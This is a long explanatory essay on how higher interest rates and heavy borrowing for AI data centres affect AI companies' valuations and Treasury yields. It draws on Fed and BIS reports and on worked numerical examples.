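The Federal Reserve described a similar pattern in its half-yearly financial stability report, published on 13 November. The S&P 500's forward P/E had fallen over the previous year because expected earnings had risen, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Fed still considered valuations high, with the P/E above its historical median. It attributed the high valuations partly to enthusiasm for AI, though worries about companies' spending and borrowing plans had tempered that enthusiasm.

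Higher yields may also have contributed to the lower P/E. But a share's price is its P/E multiplied by its earnings, and in the months to September expected earnings rose by more than the P/E fell.

AI companies contributed to the growth in profits. Even in Michel Lerner's sceptical analysis, the cash return on investment at semiconductor companies triples between 2024 and 2027. Laura Cooper of Nuveen expects the growth to continue. In late October, after AI shares had fallen for weeks, she told clients that "the AI theme is intact", according to MarketWatch. She thought data-centre construction had become more uneven but was not over.

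Cooper's main evidence is the hyperscalers' backlogs, the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but not yet received. A backlog is better evidence than an analyst's forecast because customers have signed contracts. It also addresses the common worry that companies are building data centres before anyone has agreed to use them. Cooper added that credit markets were not yet showing signs of trouble. The Fed's November report broadly supports this. Spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds had changed little since its spring report, though those on riskier bonds had risen slightly.

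But a backlog measures revenue rather than profit. A hyperscaler that agreed a price before its borrowing and construction costs rose will earn less from the contract than it expected. Backlogs also cover only a limited period. For the example company, contracts guaranteeing the first five years of payments would secure only 21% of its value at a 9% discount rate. The rest would depend on demand after the contracts ended. The asset manager Vanguard similarly argues that strong earnings growth can perhaps justify high technology valuations for the next year or two but is a near-term phenomenon.

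### The earnings yield and the bond yield

Investors often judge whether profits are keeping up with interest rates by comparing the earnings yield with the bond yield. The earnings yield is the inverse of the P/E, so a share with a forward P/E of 25 has a forward earnings yield of 1 ÷ 25 = 4%. Subtracting the ten-year Treasury yield from the earnings yield gives a rough estimate of the equity risk premium. Wall Street has long called this comparison the "Fed model", although the Fed never officially adopted it.

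ETF Trends put the S&P 500's forward earnings yield at roughly 4.1% in 2025, equivalent to a P/E of 24.4. The ten-year Treasury yield was between 4.3% and 4.6% for much of that year, so the earnings yield was 0.2 to 0.5 points lower. At the start of December 2026 the ten-year yield was 4.98%. For the earnings yield to match that, the forward P/E would have to be 20.1. Keeping the earnings yield 0.35 points below the ten-year yield, the middle of the 2025 range, would require an earnings yield of 4.63%, or a P/E of 21.6. For the P/E to fall from 24.4 to 21.6, expected earnings would have to rise about 13% more than share prices.

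Shares can return more than safe bonds even when the gap is negative, because a bond's interest payments are fixed in dollars, while companies can usually raise their prices with inflation. The economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that investors were wrongly discounting real profits at nominal interest rates, and that high inflation had therefore left US shares far too cheap. In *Fight the Fed Model* (2003), the investor Clifford Asness made a related case against comparing the two yields. He accepted that the comparison helped to explain how investors priced shares, but found that it predicted their long-run returns poorly.

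Suppose a company pays out all its profit and has an earnings yield of 5%. Its profit grows only with inflation, which is 3%, so its shareholders earn about 8% a year. That is three points more than a Treasury bond yielding 5%, even though the gap between the earnings yield and the bond yield is zero. If expected inflation and the bond yield both rise by one point, the gap falls to −1 point, but the shares still return three points more than the bond.

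The usual remedy is to subtract the real Treasury yield, rather than the nominal one, from the earnings yield. The Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* does this and describes the result as a crude measure of the equity premium. If investors expected inflation of 2.5%, a nominal yield of 4.98% would mean a real yield of about 2.5%, and with an earnings yield of 4.63% the gap would be about 2.1 points. That is positive, but it does not make shares cheap by historical standards. 樊 reports that the Fed found in November that the equity premium was still near the low end of its historical distribution. Correcting for inflation also explains little of the gap's narrowing since summer, because real rates accounted for most of the rise in longer-term yields.

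Even the corrected gap leaves out real growth. In the earlier table of multiples, the company with a forward P/E of 25 had an earnings yield of 4%, but its shareholders earned 8% a year because profitable growth added the other four points. A small gap might therefore be reasonable for AI companies if their growth is as profitable as investors hope. But a small gap also means that investors are relying heavily on growth forecasts and have less compensation than usual if those forecasts are wrong.

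### How reliable the forecasts are

An investment boom can raise total profits before anyone knows whether the investment was worthwhile. Suppose a hyperscaler buys chips for $100 from a chipmaker, which makes a profit of $50 on the sale. The chipmaker records its profit at once, but the hyperscaler spreads the cost over five years, at $20 a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $30 even if the chips earn nothing. In each of the next four years, it is $20 lower than it would have been without the purchase, unless the hyperscaler finds paying customers or keeps buying chips. An index containing both companies would have a lower P/E during the boom and look cheaper than it was.

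AI companies are also each other's customers and investors. The Fed's November report highlights "circular financing", in which chipmakers and hyperscalers invest in smaller companies that then buy from them. 樊 notes that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers use as loan collateral. The report warns that in a downturn the larger companies could lose much more than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

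For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on computing power from a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler then spends $6 billion of it on chips from the chipmaker. The hyperscaler reports $10 billion of revenue and the chipmaker $6 billion, all of which began as the chipmaker's own cash. The chipmaker's $10 billion counts as an investment, so it doesn't reduce profit.

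The sales in such an arrangement are real, and the developer may well use the computing power to win customers from outside the industry. If it does, the chipmaker has made a good investment and the revenue will continue without further support. But forecasts for the developer, the hyperscaler and the chipmaker all depend on the same outside customers, so strong expected earnings at the three companies are weaker evidence than they appear. A large backlog may also consist partly of commitments that customers can meet only by raising more money.

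Profit growth also depends more on yields than the optimistic case assumes. When borrowing becomes more expensive, a developer or neocloud that relies on outside funding may cut its orders, which lowers its suppliers' expected growth just as their discount rates are rising. If the example company's discount rate rose to 10% and its growth after year six fell from 4% to 3%, its value would fall 32% to $89 billion.

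## The view that borrowing costs matter more than valuation multiples

On this view, interest rates affect AI shares mainly through the cost and supply of finance, and valuation multiples are secondary. Higher rates raise costs for a company that builds with borrowed money and may leave it unable to finish what it has started, while a company that funds its growth from profits can keep to its plans even if its share price falls.

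Higher borrowing costs can reduce a company's profit, whereas a higher discount rate lowers only what investors pay for that profit. Suppose a neocloud makes an operating profit of $2.4 billion a year and owes $20 billion at a floating rate of 9%. It pays $1.8 billion in interest, which leaves $0.6 billion before tax. If the rate rises to 10%, interest rises to $2 billion and pre-tax profit falls to $0.4 billion. Profit is then a third lower, so the share price also falls by a third if the P/E stays the same.

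### From government yields to project returns

A company borrows at the Treasury yield plus its credit spread. With the ten-year Treasury yield at 5%, a hyperscaler with a spread of one percentage point would pay 6%, and a neocloud with a spread of four points would pay 9%. If the Treasury yield rises by a point and spreads stay the same, both pay a point more on new borrowing.

Floating-rate debt becomes more expensive almost as soon as interest rates rise. Neoclouds often take out floating-rate loans against their chips, according to *Building AI on credit* (Drehmann and Eren, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. But floating rates usually follow short-term interest rates, and the Fed had raised its policy rate by only a quarter of a point by the start of December 2026. Unless their spreads have widened, these borrowers' rates have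 so far risen by less than the 0.8-point rise in the ten-year yield.

A company pays the same interest on a fixed-rate bond until it has to refinance the bond at maturity. If a company owes $60 billion at 6% and a fifth of the debt matures each year, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates adds $120 million to its annual interest bill in the first year and $600 million by the fifth.

Higher interest rates also affect companies that don't borrow, by raising the rents they pay. A developer needs enough rent to repay its lenders and make a profit, so when its loans cost more, it asks its next tenant for a higher rent. A tenant with a fixed-rent lease doesn't pay more until the lease ends. If the developer agreed to the rent before fixing the interest rate on its loan, the developer bears the whole increase in borrowing costs.

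Higher rates raise a company's cost of capital, which is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. A new project must then earn a higher return to be worth building.

### A data centre and its chips

Suppose a data centre without its chips costs $100 million and earns $12 million a year, after running costs, for 15 years. It is then worth nothing. Payments of A dollars a year for ever would be worth A/r at a discount rate of r. Subtracting the payments after year n, which are worth A/r ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ today, gives the value of the first n:

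V = (A/r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ)

At a discount rate of 8%, the data centre is worth $102.7 million, which is $2.7 million more than its cost. At 9%, it is worth $96.7 million, $3.3 million less than its cost, so it is no longer worth building even though the tenant pays the same rent. The project's own return is about 8.4%, the discount rate at which its value equals its cost.

Chips also cost $100 million in this example but wear out or become obsolete sooner. They earn $25.5 million a year for five years.

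| Asset | Value at 8% | Value at 9% | Fall | Average wait for the money, at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 15 years | $102.7m | $96.7m | 5.8% | 6.6 years |
| Chips, 5 years | $101.8m | $99.2m | 2.6% | 2.8 years |

The extra point makes both investments unprofitable, but the data centre loses more than twice as much value because its owner waits longer for the money. At 8%, the data centre must earn $11.7 million a year to break even. In the first year, $8 million of that is the return on the $100 million invested, and $3.7 million recovers the cost. The chips must earn $25 million a year, of which $8 million is the return and $17 million recovers the cost. An extra percentage point raises the return portion, which is a larger share of the data centre's income, so the data centre's break-even rent rises by 6%, to $12.4 million, while the chips' break-even income rises by less than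 3%.

That doesn't make chips safer. If a new generation made them worthless after four years, they would be worth $84.5 million at 8%, a loss more than six times the one from an extra percentage point. Lenders take this risk into account. CoreWeave's lenders write down the value of its chips in equal steps over six years, with no allowance for resale value, according to *The Second Contract*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Drehmann and Eren point out that a building is easier to lend against because another tenant can use it, along with its power connection and cooling plant.

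The example leaves out construction time. If a developer spends the $100 million evenly over two years, it borrows each dollar for a year on average before any rent arrives. An extra percentage point of interest therefore adds about $1 million to the cost.

Higher rates also reduce how much a project can borrow. Suppose a project costs $100 million and the lender requires rent to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payment. With $12 million of rent, the payment can't exceed $9.2 million, which would repay a 15-year loan of $84 million at 7% but only $79 million at 8%. The developer's own contribution rises from $16 million to $21 million, an increase of nearly a third. A developer with several projects under way may not have the money, so it might cancel one that would still have been profitable. The chipmaker would then lose a sale, even if it has no debt of its own.

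### What debt does to the value of shares

The example company from the discount-rate argument, which has no free cash flow until year six, is worth $130 billion at a discount rate of 9% and $103.5 billion at 10%. Suppose it has $60 billion of debt, and that those rates are its average cost of capital. Lenders have first claim on the company's value, so its shares are worth $70 billion at 9% and $43.5 billion at 10%. The one-point rise lowers the value of the company by 20% and the value of its shares by 38%.

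| Debt | Shares at 9% | Shares at 10% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $130bn | $103.5bn | 20% |
| $30bn | $100bn | $73.5bn | 27% |
| $60bn | $70bn | $43.5bn | 38% |
| $90bn | $40bn | $13.5bn | 66% |

The loss is $26.5 billion in every row, but it falls on a smaller amount of shareholders' money when there is more debt.

In the table, the debt is still worth its face value after rates rise. This is about right if the company pays a floating rate or has to refinance soon. But suppose it owes the $60 billion at a fixed 6% for ten years, and the market rate for such debt rises to 7%. The company still pays $3.6 billion a year in interest, which is $0.6 billion less than it would pay at the new rate. Ten years of that saving are worth $4.2 billion today, so the debt is worth only $55.8 billion. That leaves $47.7 billion for shareholders, a fall of 32% instead of 38%. The lenders bear the rest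 of the loss, because their bonds pay 6% when new ones pay 7%.

Fixed-rate debt protects a company from rising rates only on what it has already borrowed. The example company has no free cash flow for five years, so it must borrow even to pay its interest, which it can do only if lenders keep agreeing to lend. By the end of year five, its $60 billion of debt would have grown to $80.3 billion at 6% interest, or $84.2 billion at 7%.

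If lenders refuse, the company may have to sell new shares, and a lower valuation makes that more expensive. To raise $10 billion, it must give new investors 12.5% of the company if its existing shares are worth $70 billion, but about 19% if they are worth $43.5 billion. Valuations and financing costs are therefore more closely linked than the two sides of the debate sometimes assume.

Analysts can also easily count the cost of debt twice. The $43.5 billion valuation already includes the effect of more expensive debt, because the return lenders require is part of the 10% average. Also deducting $0.6 billion of extra interest from the company's cash flow every year, forever, would remove another $6 billion at a 10% discount rate, leaving $37.5 billion and an apparent fall of 46%. Deducting interest is correct only if the analyst discounts the remaining cash at the return shareholders alone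 require and does not subtract the debt again at the end.

### The scale of borrowing

In its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, the Fed looked closely for the first time at how companies are financing data centres. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowing linked to "advanced computing", roughly the Fed's term for AI infrastructure, had passed $680 billion for the year by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the year's bond issuance by non-financial companies rated investment-grade (judged unlikely to default), up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put outstanding public debt linked to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, but private loans make the total harder to measure.

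A share of 31% matters because fund managers usually limit how much they lend to one industry. As they approach those limits, they may ask for a higher spread to buy more AI bonds, whatever happens to Treasury yields.

The Fed also examined seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Their recorded debt had already passed $800 billion by mid-year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in a speech in Milan on 16 November that the debt would probably pass $800 billion before the end of the year.

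Barr drew more attention to the companies' off-balance-sheet commitments, which could reach $3 trillion or more. These had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). They consist of more than $1 trillion in leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts, including "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered.

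The Fed cautions that the $3 trillion is not directly comparable with debt. The figure is undiscounted, so it counts a payment due in 15 years as if it were due today. A trillion dollars of rent in equal yearly payments over 15 years has a present value of about $650 billion at a 6% discount rate. The companies will also receive computing power, chips or electricity for most of the money, and they will never have to pay some of the guarantees.

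Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion. That included $1.14 trillion in leases yet to start, $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, and only $115 billion, or about 4%, in guarantees for other companies. A guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia signed in August would raise the share from guarantees to about 7%. The Fed has not published its own breakdown, so the match may not be exact.

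If that breakdown is roughly right, the $3 trillion is mostly the companies' own future spending, and relatively little of it is a promise to rescue others. The figure still supports the argument about borrowing costs, because a company that has signed a take-or-pay contract can't easily spend less when borrowing becomes more expensive. If its cash flow falls short, it must borrow at whatever rate lenders then charge.

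### How a strong company's lease helps a weaker one borrow

Much of the borrowing for data centres depends on a promise to pay from a large company other than the borrower. Suppose a developer with no credit rating wants to borrow $80 million for 15 years to build a data centre that will earn $12 million a year. A lender relying on the developer alone might charge 10%, making the yearly payment $10.5 million. If a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease, the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's rent instead and might charge 7%. The payment would then be $8.8 million, and the developer would keep $3.2 million a year instead of $1.5 million.

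Usually a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, owns the building and borrows the money. According to Drehmann and Eren, its lenders get a claim on the building and the rent. Hyperscalers sometimes sign only a short lease with options to renew, which would normally worry a lender. They may then add a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the building is later worth less than an agreed amount. If the agreed amount is $70 million and the building is worth $50 million, the hyperscaler pays $20 million.

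Chipmakers offer similar support. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee covers a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent, and the maximum Nvidia could owe falls over 20 years.

BIS researchers call such arrangements "shadow borrowing", because they work much like debt but mostly stay off the large companies' balance sheets. They make data centres cheaper to finance, at least while the guarantor is financially strong, but they tie many projects to the credit of a few companies. If lenders became less confident in one hyperscaler, every developer relying on its leases might have to pay more for its next loan.

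Higher interest rates could also reduce the supply of loans. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes how they lower the value of the fixed-rate assets that financial companies already own, which could leave those companies less able to lend. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt from data-centre projects. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers and others involved in the boom. Barr warned that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because it is "hard to know where risk resides".

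Market participants share some of this concern. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of respondents named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. But only 23 people took part, and they worried about high share prices as well as debt.

### Narrow spreads and strong earnings

Credit spreads should have widened if finance for AI were becoming scarce, but for most borrowers they haven't. The Fed's November figures show corporate bond spreads still below their long-run median, according to 樊 of Yicai. Drehmann and Eren looked at days in 2026 with news about AI financing and found only small, short-lived movements in investment-grade spreads, though they think continued borrowing at this pace could have a larger effect. This is good evidence that strong companies can still borrow easily.

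A narrow spread is weaker evidence about hyperscalers' shares than about their debt. It doesn't offset a higher Treasury yield, so a hyperscaler whose spread stayed the same in 2026 still pays about 0.8 percentage points more for new ten-year debt than it did in January. Lenders can also be safe while shareholders lose heavily. When the example company's value falls from $130 billion to $103.5 billion, it is still worth 1.7 times its $60 billion of debt, so its lenders have little reason to worry about default, but its shareholders have lost 38%. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), another BIS paper, noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing.

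Average spreads are also a poor guide to borrowing costs for weaker companies. CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in October while most investment-grade spreads barely moved. Developers and neoclouds such as CoreWeave are the companies that most need new loans.

Hyperscalers' high profits are a stronger reply. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, told Reuters in August that companies with high earnings were managing the increase in AI borrowing, which made him less worried about financial stability, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). The Fed similarly notes that strong cash flow limited hyperscalers' need to issue debt until 2026. It compares the present boom with the telecom boom of the 1990s, when companies relied more on debt for a similar level of investment.

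Interest costs are small compared with what these companies spend. An extra percentage point of interest on all $800 billion of the seven companies' debt would cost them $8 billion a year. Drehmann and Eren expect the capital expenditure of just the five largest hyperscalers to exceed $800 billion in 2026, about a hundred times as much. Much of the debt is also long-term, so the extra cost would build up slowly. Interest bills alone therefore seem unlikely to explain a large fall in hyperscalers' shares.

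However, high earnings now don't show that the new data centres will earn enough. Williams spoke before the ten-year yield passed 5%, and was discussing the stability of the financial system, which can survive a large fall in share prices. Drehmann and Eren add that past credit booms that ended well looked much like those that ended in crisis until it became clear whether the investment had made the economy more productive.

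### How slowly companies change their required returns

In the data-centre example, a company stops building as soon as its cost of capital passes 8.4%. Real companies rarely react so quickly. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, studied conference calls between managers and investors from 2002 to 2021. They and their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs and recorded managers' estimates of their cost of capital and the returns they required from new projects. The data cover about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries.

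Managers revised their estimates of the cost of capital fairly often, and the estimates followed interest rates and share prices. But the returns they required from projects changed much less.

| Years between observations | Change in required return for each one-point change in cost of capital | Share of required returns that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | About 0 | 17% |
| 3–4 | 0.25 points | 33% |
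| 12 or more | 0.6 points | About 75% |

These required returns affect spending. When a company's required return was one percentage point higher, its investment rate over the following year was 0.8 percentage points lower. Since most companies take years to change their required returns, Gormsen and Huber calculate that investment is only about a tenth as sensitive to the cost of capital as a standard model implies.

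Companies can wait because they usually require a return above their cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber's summary of their work, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), puts the average gap at three percentage points. A company with a cost of capital of 8% would then require 11%, so it would not have approved the data centre in the example. It would want at least $13.9 million a year instead of $12 million. A data centre earning that much is worth $119 million at 8% and $112 million at 9%, comfortably more than its cost in both cases.

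A one-point rise in yields is therefore unlikely to stop the boom on its own, at least at companies that set their own required returns. But the evidence comes from a period when the cost of capital was mostly falling. Managers often told investors they kept required returns stable to avoid spending too freely when money was cheap. That reason doesn't apply when money becomes more expensive, so companies may raise required returns faster than they lowered them.

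Developers and neoclouds also have less choice than hyperscalers. A hyperscaler can accept a thinner margin, but a developer that needs to borrow most of a building's cost must satisfy its lender now. The size of developers' and neoclouds' margins is harder to guess. Companies tend to have wider margins when they face little competition or struggle to raise money. Neoclouds' competition suggests narrow margins, but their difficulty raising money suggests wide ones.

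Slow adjustment is better for suppliers than for the companies building data centres. If hyperscalers continue investing as before, Nvidia keeps its orders. But each new data centre is worth less to the hyperscaler's shareholders than it would have been at the old interest rate, and one that earns less than the new cost of capital reduces the value of their shares.

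## Whether AI borrowing is itself raising interest rates

AI companies now borrow so much that they may be pushing up the ten-year Treasury yield, which the arguments so far have treated as beyond their influence. If so, the data-centre boom is partly responsible for the higher discount rate on these companies' shares. Economists disagree about how large this effect is, and some doubt that it matters at all.

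### How a company's bonds can raise Treasury yields

Pension funds and insurers buy long-dated bonds because they have payments to make decades from now. When Amazon or Alphabet sells $5–6 billion of thirty-year bonds, it competes with the Treasury for these investors' money, as TwentyFour AM's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* explains. If they buy the company's bonds instead, the Treasury may have to offer a higher yield to attract other buyers. Some buyers of the corporate bonds also protect themselves against rising interest rates by selling Treasuries of the same maturity, which pushes Treasury yields up further.

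The maturity of the bonds matters as well as the amount borrowed. If yields rise from 5% to 5.1%, a ten-year bond loses about 0.8% of its value and a thirty-year bond about 1.5%. An investor who buys $1 billion of thirty-year bonds therefore takes on roughly as much interest-rate risk as one who buys $2 billion of ten-year bonds. Analysts measure the supply of this risk, called duration, in "ten-year equivalents".

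Companies can also add to the supply of duration without selling long bonds. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a note by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes how they can do this with interest-rate swaps. Private lenders usually charge a floating rate, so a data-centre owner may add a swap, a contract under which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. Whoever takes the other side bears much the same risk as the owner of a long bond. Such swaps may have been equivalent to $50 billion of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

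Hyperscaler bonds can also increase the duration the market has to absorb when investors buy them instead of bank bonds, even if the total amount of debt stays the same. Banks typically use swaps to turn their fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt, so their borrowing adds little duration overall.

AI borrowing could raise interest rates even without a fixed pool of savings. Banks create deposits when they lend, as *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) points out, so borrowing to build a data centre doesn't use up money that the government would otherwise have borrowed. But investors will hold only so much long-dated debt at a given yield.

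### The effect of investment demand

Building data centres could raise interest rates even if no company borrowed to do it. Suppose a hyperscaler spends $50 billion that it had been keeping in Treasury bills. It stops lending that money to the government and competes with other firms for electricians and turbines. If the economy has few idle workers and factories, the Fed may have to keep its policy rate higher to prevent inflation. Longer-term yields then rise because investors expect a higher policy rate.

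A glut of long-dated bonds should mainly raise the term premium, while higher investment demand should mainly raise the short-term rates that investors expect. Higher investment demand harms shareholders less, because it also raises profits at some companies.

BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hill, a strategist at Barclays, thought the rise in yields in spring 2026 was consistent with an AI investment boom. Real yields had risen while inflation expectations stayed fairly steady, whereas in a typical inflation scare long-term expectations would have risen sharply too. But real yields include part of the term premium, so a heavy supply of bonds from companies or the government could produce the same pattern, which makes the causes hard to separate in practice.

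### Warsh and "reverse crowding out"

After the Fed raised its policy rate in September, a reporter asked Kevin Warsh why the ten-year yield had gone up. He replied that hyperscalers were raising money, so "the competition for capital is real", and he thought this "partly explains the increase in yields". According to Roytburg, he also cited a stronger economy and the Iran war, and said his list was not exhaustive.

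Warsh left out the federal deficit, the explanation most bond investors give. He prefers to leave fiscal policy to Congress, so the omission is weak evidence of how much he thinks the deficit matters. The reasons he did give overlap, because data-centre construction is part of why the economy was strong.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a similar argument, describing much corporate borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic" because companies expect such high returns from AI that they hardly care what interest rate they pay. If he is right, higher yields do little to reduce these companies' borrowing, so yields must rise further until other borrowers borrow less or investors buy more bonds.

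The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that corporate borrowing is crowding out government borrowing, the reverse of what economists have traditionally worried about (Ma, 2026, *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out'*). Companies selling so many bonds would normally have to pay a larger premium over Treasuries, but credit spreads had barely widened. Yardeni concluded that Treasury yields had risen instead, because money going into corporate bonds was not going into Treasuries.

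Yardeni's firm also found that private foreign investors had bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds over twelve months, compared with $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). But Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that the corporate market isn't deep enough for a full move out of Treasuries, and many institutions restrict how much credit risk they take.

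However, narrow spreads are weak evidence for Yardeni's conclusion. If investors sold Treasuries because they were worried about government debt, Treasury yields would also rise without spreads widening. Spreads might even shrink, because companies would look safer by comparison. Figures on who bought which bonds have a similar problem, since investors may have turned away from Treasuries for other reasons and bought corporate bonds instead.

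In a note quoted by Pound Sterling Live (2026), Goldman Sachs' trading desk blamed rising interest rates on both company and government borrowing. Financing huge deficits and perhaps more than $1 trillion a year of AI spending, the desk wrote, means selling "a lot of paper", or debt. The desk thought the resulting pressure on private borrowers had already contributed to the fall in share valuations.

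### Estimates of the effect

Most published figures measure how much AI companies borrow, not how far that borrowing raises yields. Mark (2026), in *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*, reports Nomura's estimate that technology companies' borrowing equals 25% of the Treasury's bond issuance. Srini Ramaswamy of the Dallas Fed put AI-related borrowing at about 15% of the duration the Treasury supplies, up from the one-eighth he and his colleagues forecast in February. Calculating the effect on yields from either percentage would require knowing how strongly yields respond to extra supply.

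Bank of America estimated in August that corporate bond issuance, including AI debt, had added about 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield in 2026. That would account for roughly half of the yield's rise of about 0.6 points between January and early September. But the estimate covers borrowing by all companies, so AI's contribution should be smaller, and Mark does not explain how the bank reached it.

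Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of the ten-year yield's rise between January and the start of October would be about 0.2 percentage points. ING thinks AI raises yields mostly through expectations of faster growth, and less through debt. It also thinks inflation and government deficits matter more than AI.

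In November, AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, published an estimate with a clearer method. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Fan Xia looked at days between January 2023 and October 2026 when any of five hyperscalers announced a bond sale. They excluded two Microsoft bond exchanges and two announcements that coincided with major economic data, leaving 14 sales.

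On announcement days, the ten-year yield rose about 3.8 basis points more than on other days. The term premium rose about 2.5 basis points more, while expected short-term rates did not differ significantly. Lu and Xia think both bond supply and investment demand contributed. Their results seem to fit bond supply better, since investment demand should have raised expected short-term rates.

The average rise of 3.8 basis points across the 14 announcement days would mean that AI debt has added 53 basis points only if every rise had lasted, and Lu and Xia cite BIS research suggesting that the effect is short-lived. Fourteen days is also a small sample. If the ten-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day, chance alone would shift a 14-day average by about 1.6 basis points, so the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 basis points. The estimate could also be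 too low, because investors often know that a large sale is coming and yields may rise before the announcement.

Lloyds Bank looked at longer periods and found that hyperscalers' long-term credit spreads probably lead changes in real interest rates by 20 days or more. That fits the view that AI borrowing affects Treasuries, but spreads and rates could be responding to the same news at different speeds. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* finds that some measures of demand for long-dated Treasuries have softened during the borrowing boom, but describes the possible effect of hyperscalers as modest.

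### War, the Fed and wider spreads

The bond manager PIMCO thinks analysts have overstated AI's role. Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* examines the three months after 27 February 2026, the last trading day before the Iran war. The ten-year yield rose by about 51 basis points. A statistical model attributes 38 of these to higher expected policy rates and 13 to the term premium.

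If AI debt raises yields through the term premium, it probably added no more than 13 basis points over that period, and deficits and other worries may explain part of that. But AI investment could have contributed to the other 38 basis points by strengthening the economy and making investors expect a higher policy rate. Karoui's figures are therefore better evidence against the bond-supply argument than against the investment-demand argument. They also end in May, before most of the year's rise in yields.

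Karoui finds clearer effects on the hyperscalers' own bonds. By late May these companies had sold more than 30% of the year's new thirty-year investment-grade debt, and investors were demanding higher spreads on their long bonds. Other companies were selling an unusually small proportion of their debt at that maturity, which would have offset some of the extra supply.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that these wider spreads make hyperscaler bonds compete less with Treasuries. When a hyperscaler's bond yields barely more than a Treasury, an insurer may treat the two as near substitutes. As the spread widens toward an ordinary company's, the bond appeals more to investors who want to be paid for taking credit risk.

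Wider spreads also change who bears the cost. Suppose hyperscalers must offer an extra 0.4 percentage points to sell all their bonds. If their spreads stay the same, Treasury yields have to rise by 0.4 points, which raises the discount rate for every share. If spreads widen by 0.3 points, Treasury yields have to rise by only 0.1 points. Hyperscalers pay the same either way, but other companies are much better off when spreads widen.

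MSCI accepts that the scale of AI borrowing could still push up yields on all kinds of debt. Many funds hold government and corporate bonds in a single portfolio, so the two compete for these funds' money regardless of the spread between their yields.

### How AI debt compares with government debt

The US government borrows far more than the hyperscalers do. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS reports that FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*' markets blog, found in September that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market. The blog concluded that AI borrowing was not the main explanation for higher Treasury yields. However, it also found that hyperscalers accounted for about half of the year-on-year change in the supply of duration.

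Both findings can be true. Suppose the Treasury sells $1,000 billion of long bonds one year and $1,050 billion the next, while hyperscalers' bond sales rise from $50 billion to $100 billion. The hyperscalers account for half of the increase but less than 9% of the second year's total. If investors had expected the government's borrowing, last year's yields would already have reflected it, and the hyperscalers' unexpected borrowing could explain more of this year's rise in yields. But investors might also have become less tolerant of deficits they had long known about.

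In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues that government deficits are raising interest rates. He compares what each sector of the US economy saves with what it invests. A sector that invests more than it saves must get the difference from other sectors or from abroad.

During the dot-com boom of the early 2000s, US companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. For a few years their borrowing accounted for the entire current account deficit, the amount the country draws from abroad. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still net savers, and the government absorbed other sectors' savings. Brooks concludes that the data point "overwhelmingly" to the budget deficit.

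The comparison is good evidence that AI companies have not become the economy's main borrowers. It is weaker evidence about what moves long-term yields, because net saving doesn't reflect the maturity of a company's debts and assets. If a hyperscaler sells $10 billion of thirty-year bonds and keeps the proceeds in three-month Treasury bills, its net saving doesn't change, but investors have to hold another $10 billion of long-term debt. The figures also combine hyperscalers with thousands of other companies whose saving may have risen, and they end before the summer's heavy borrowing.

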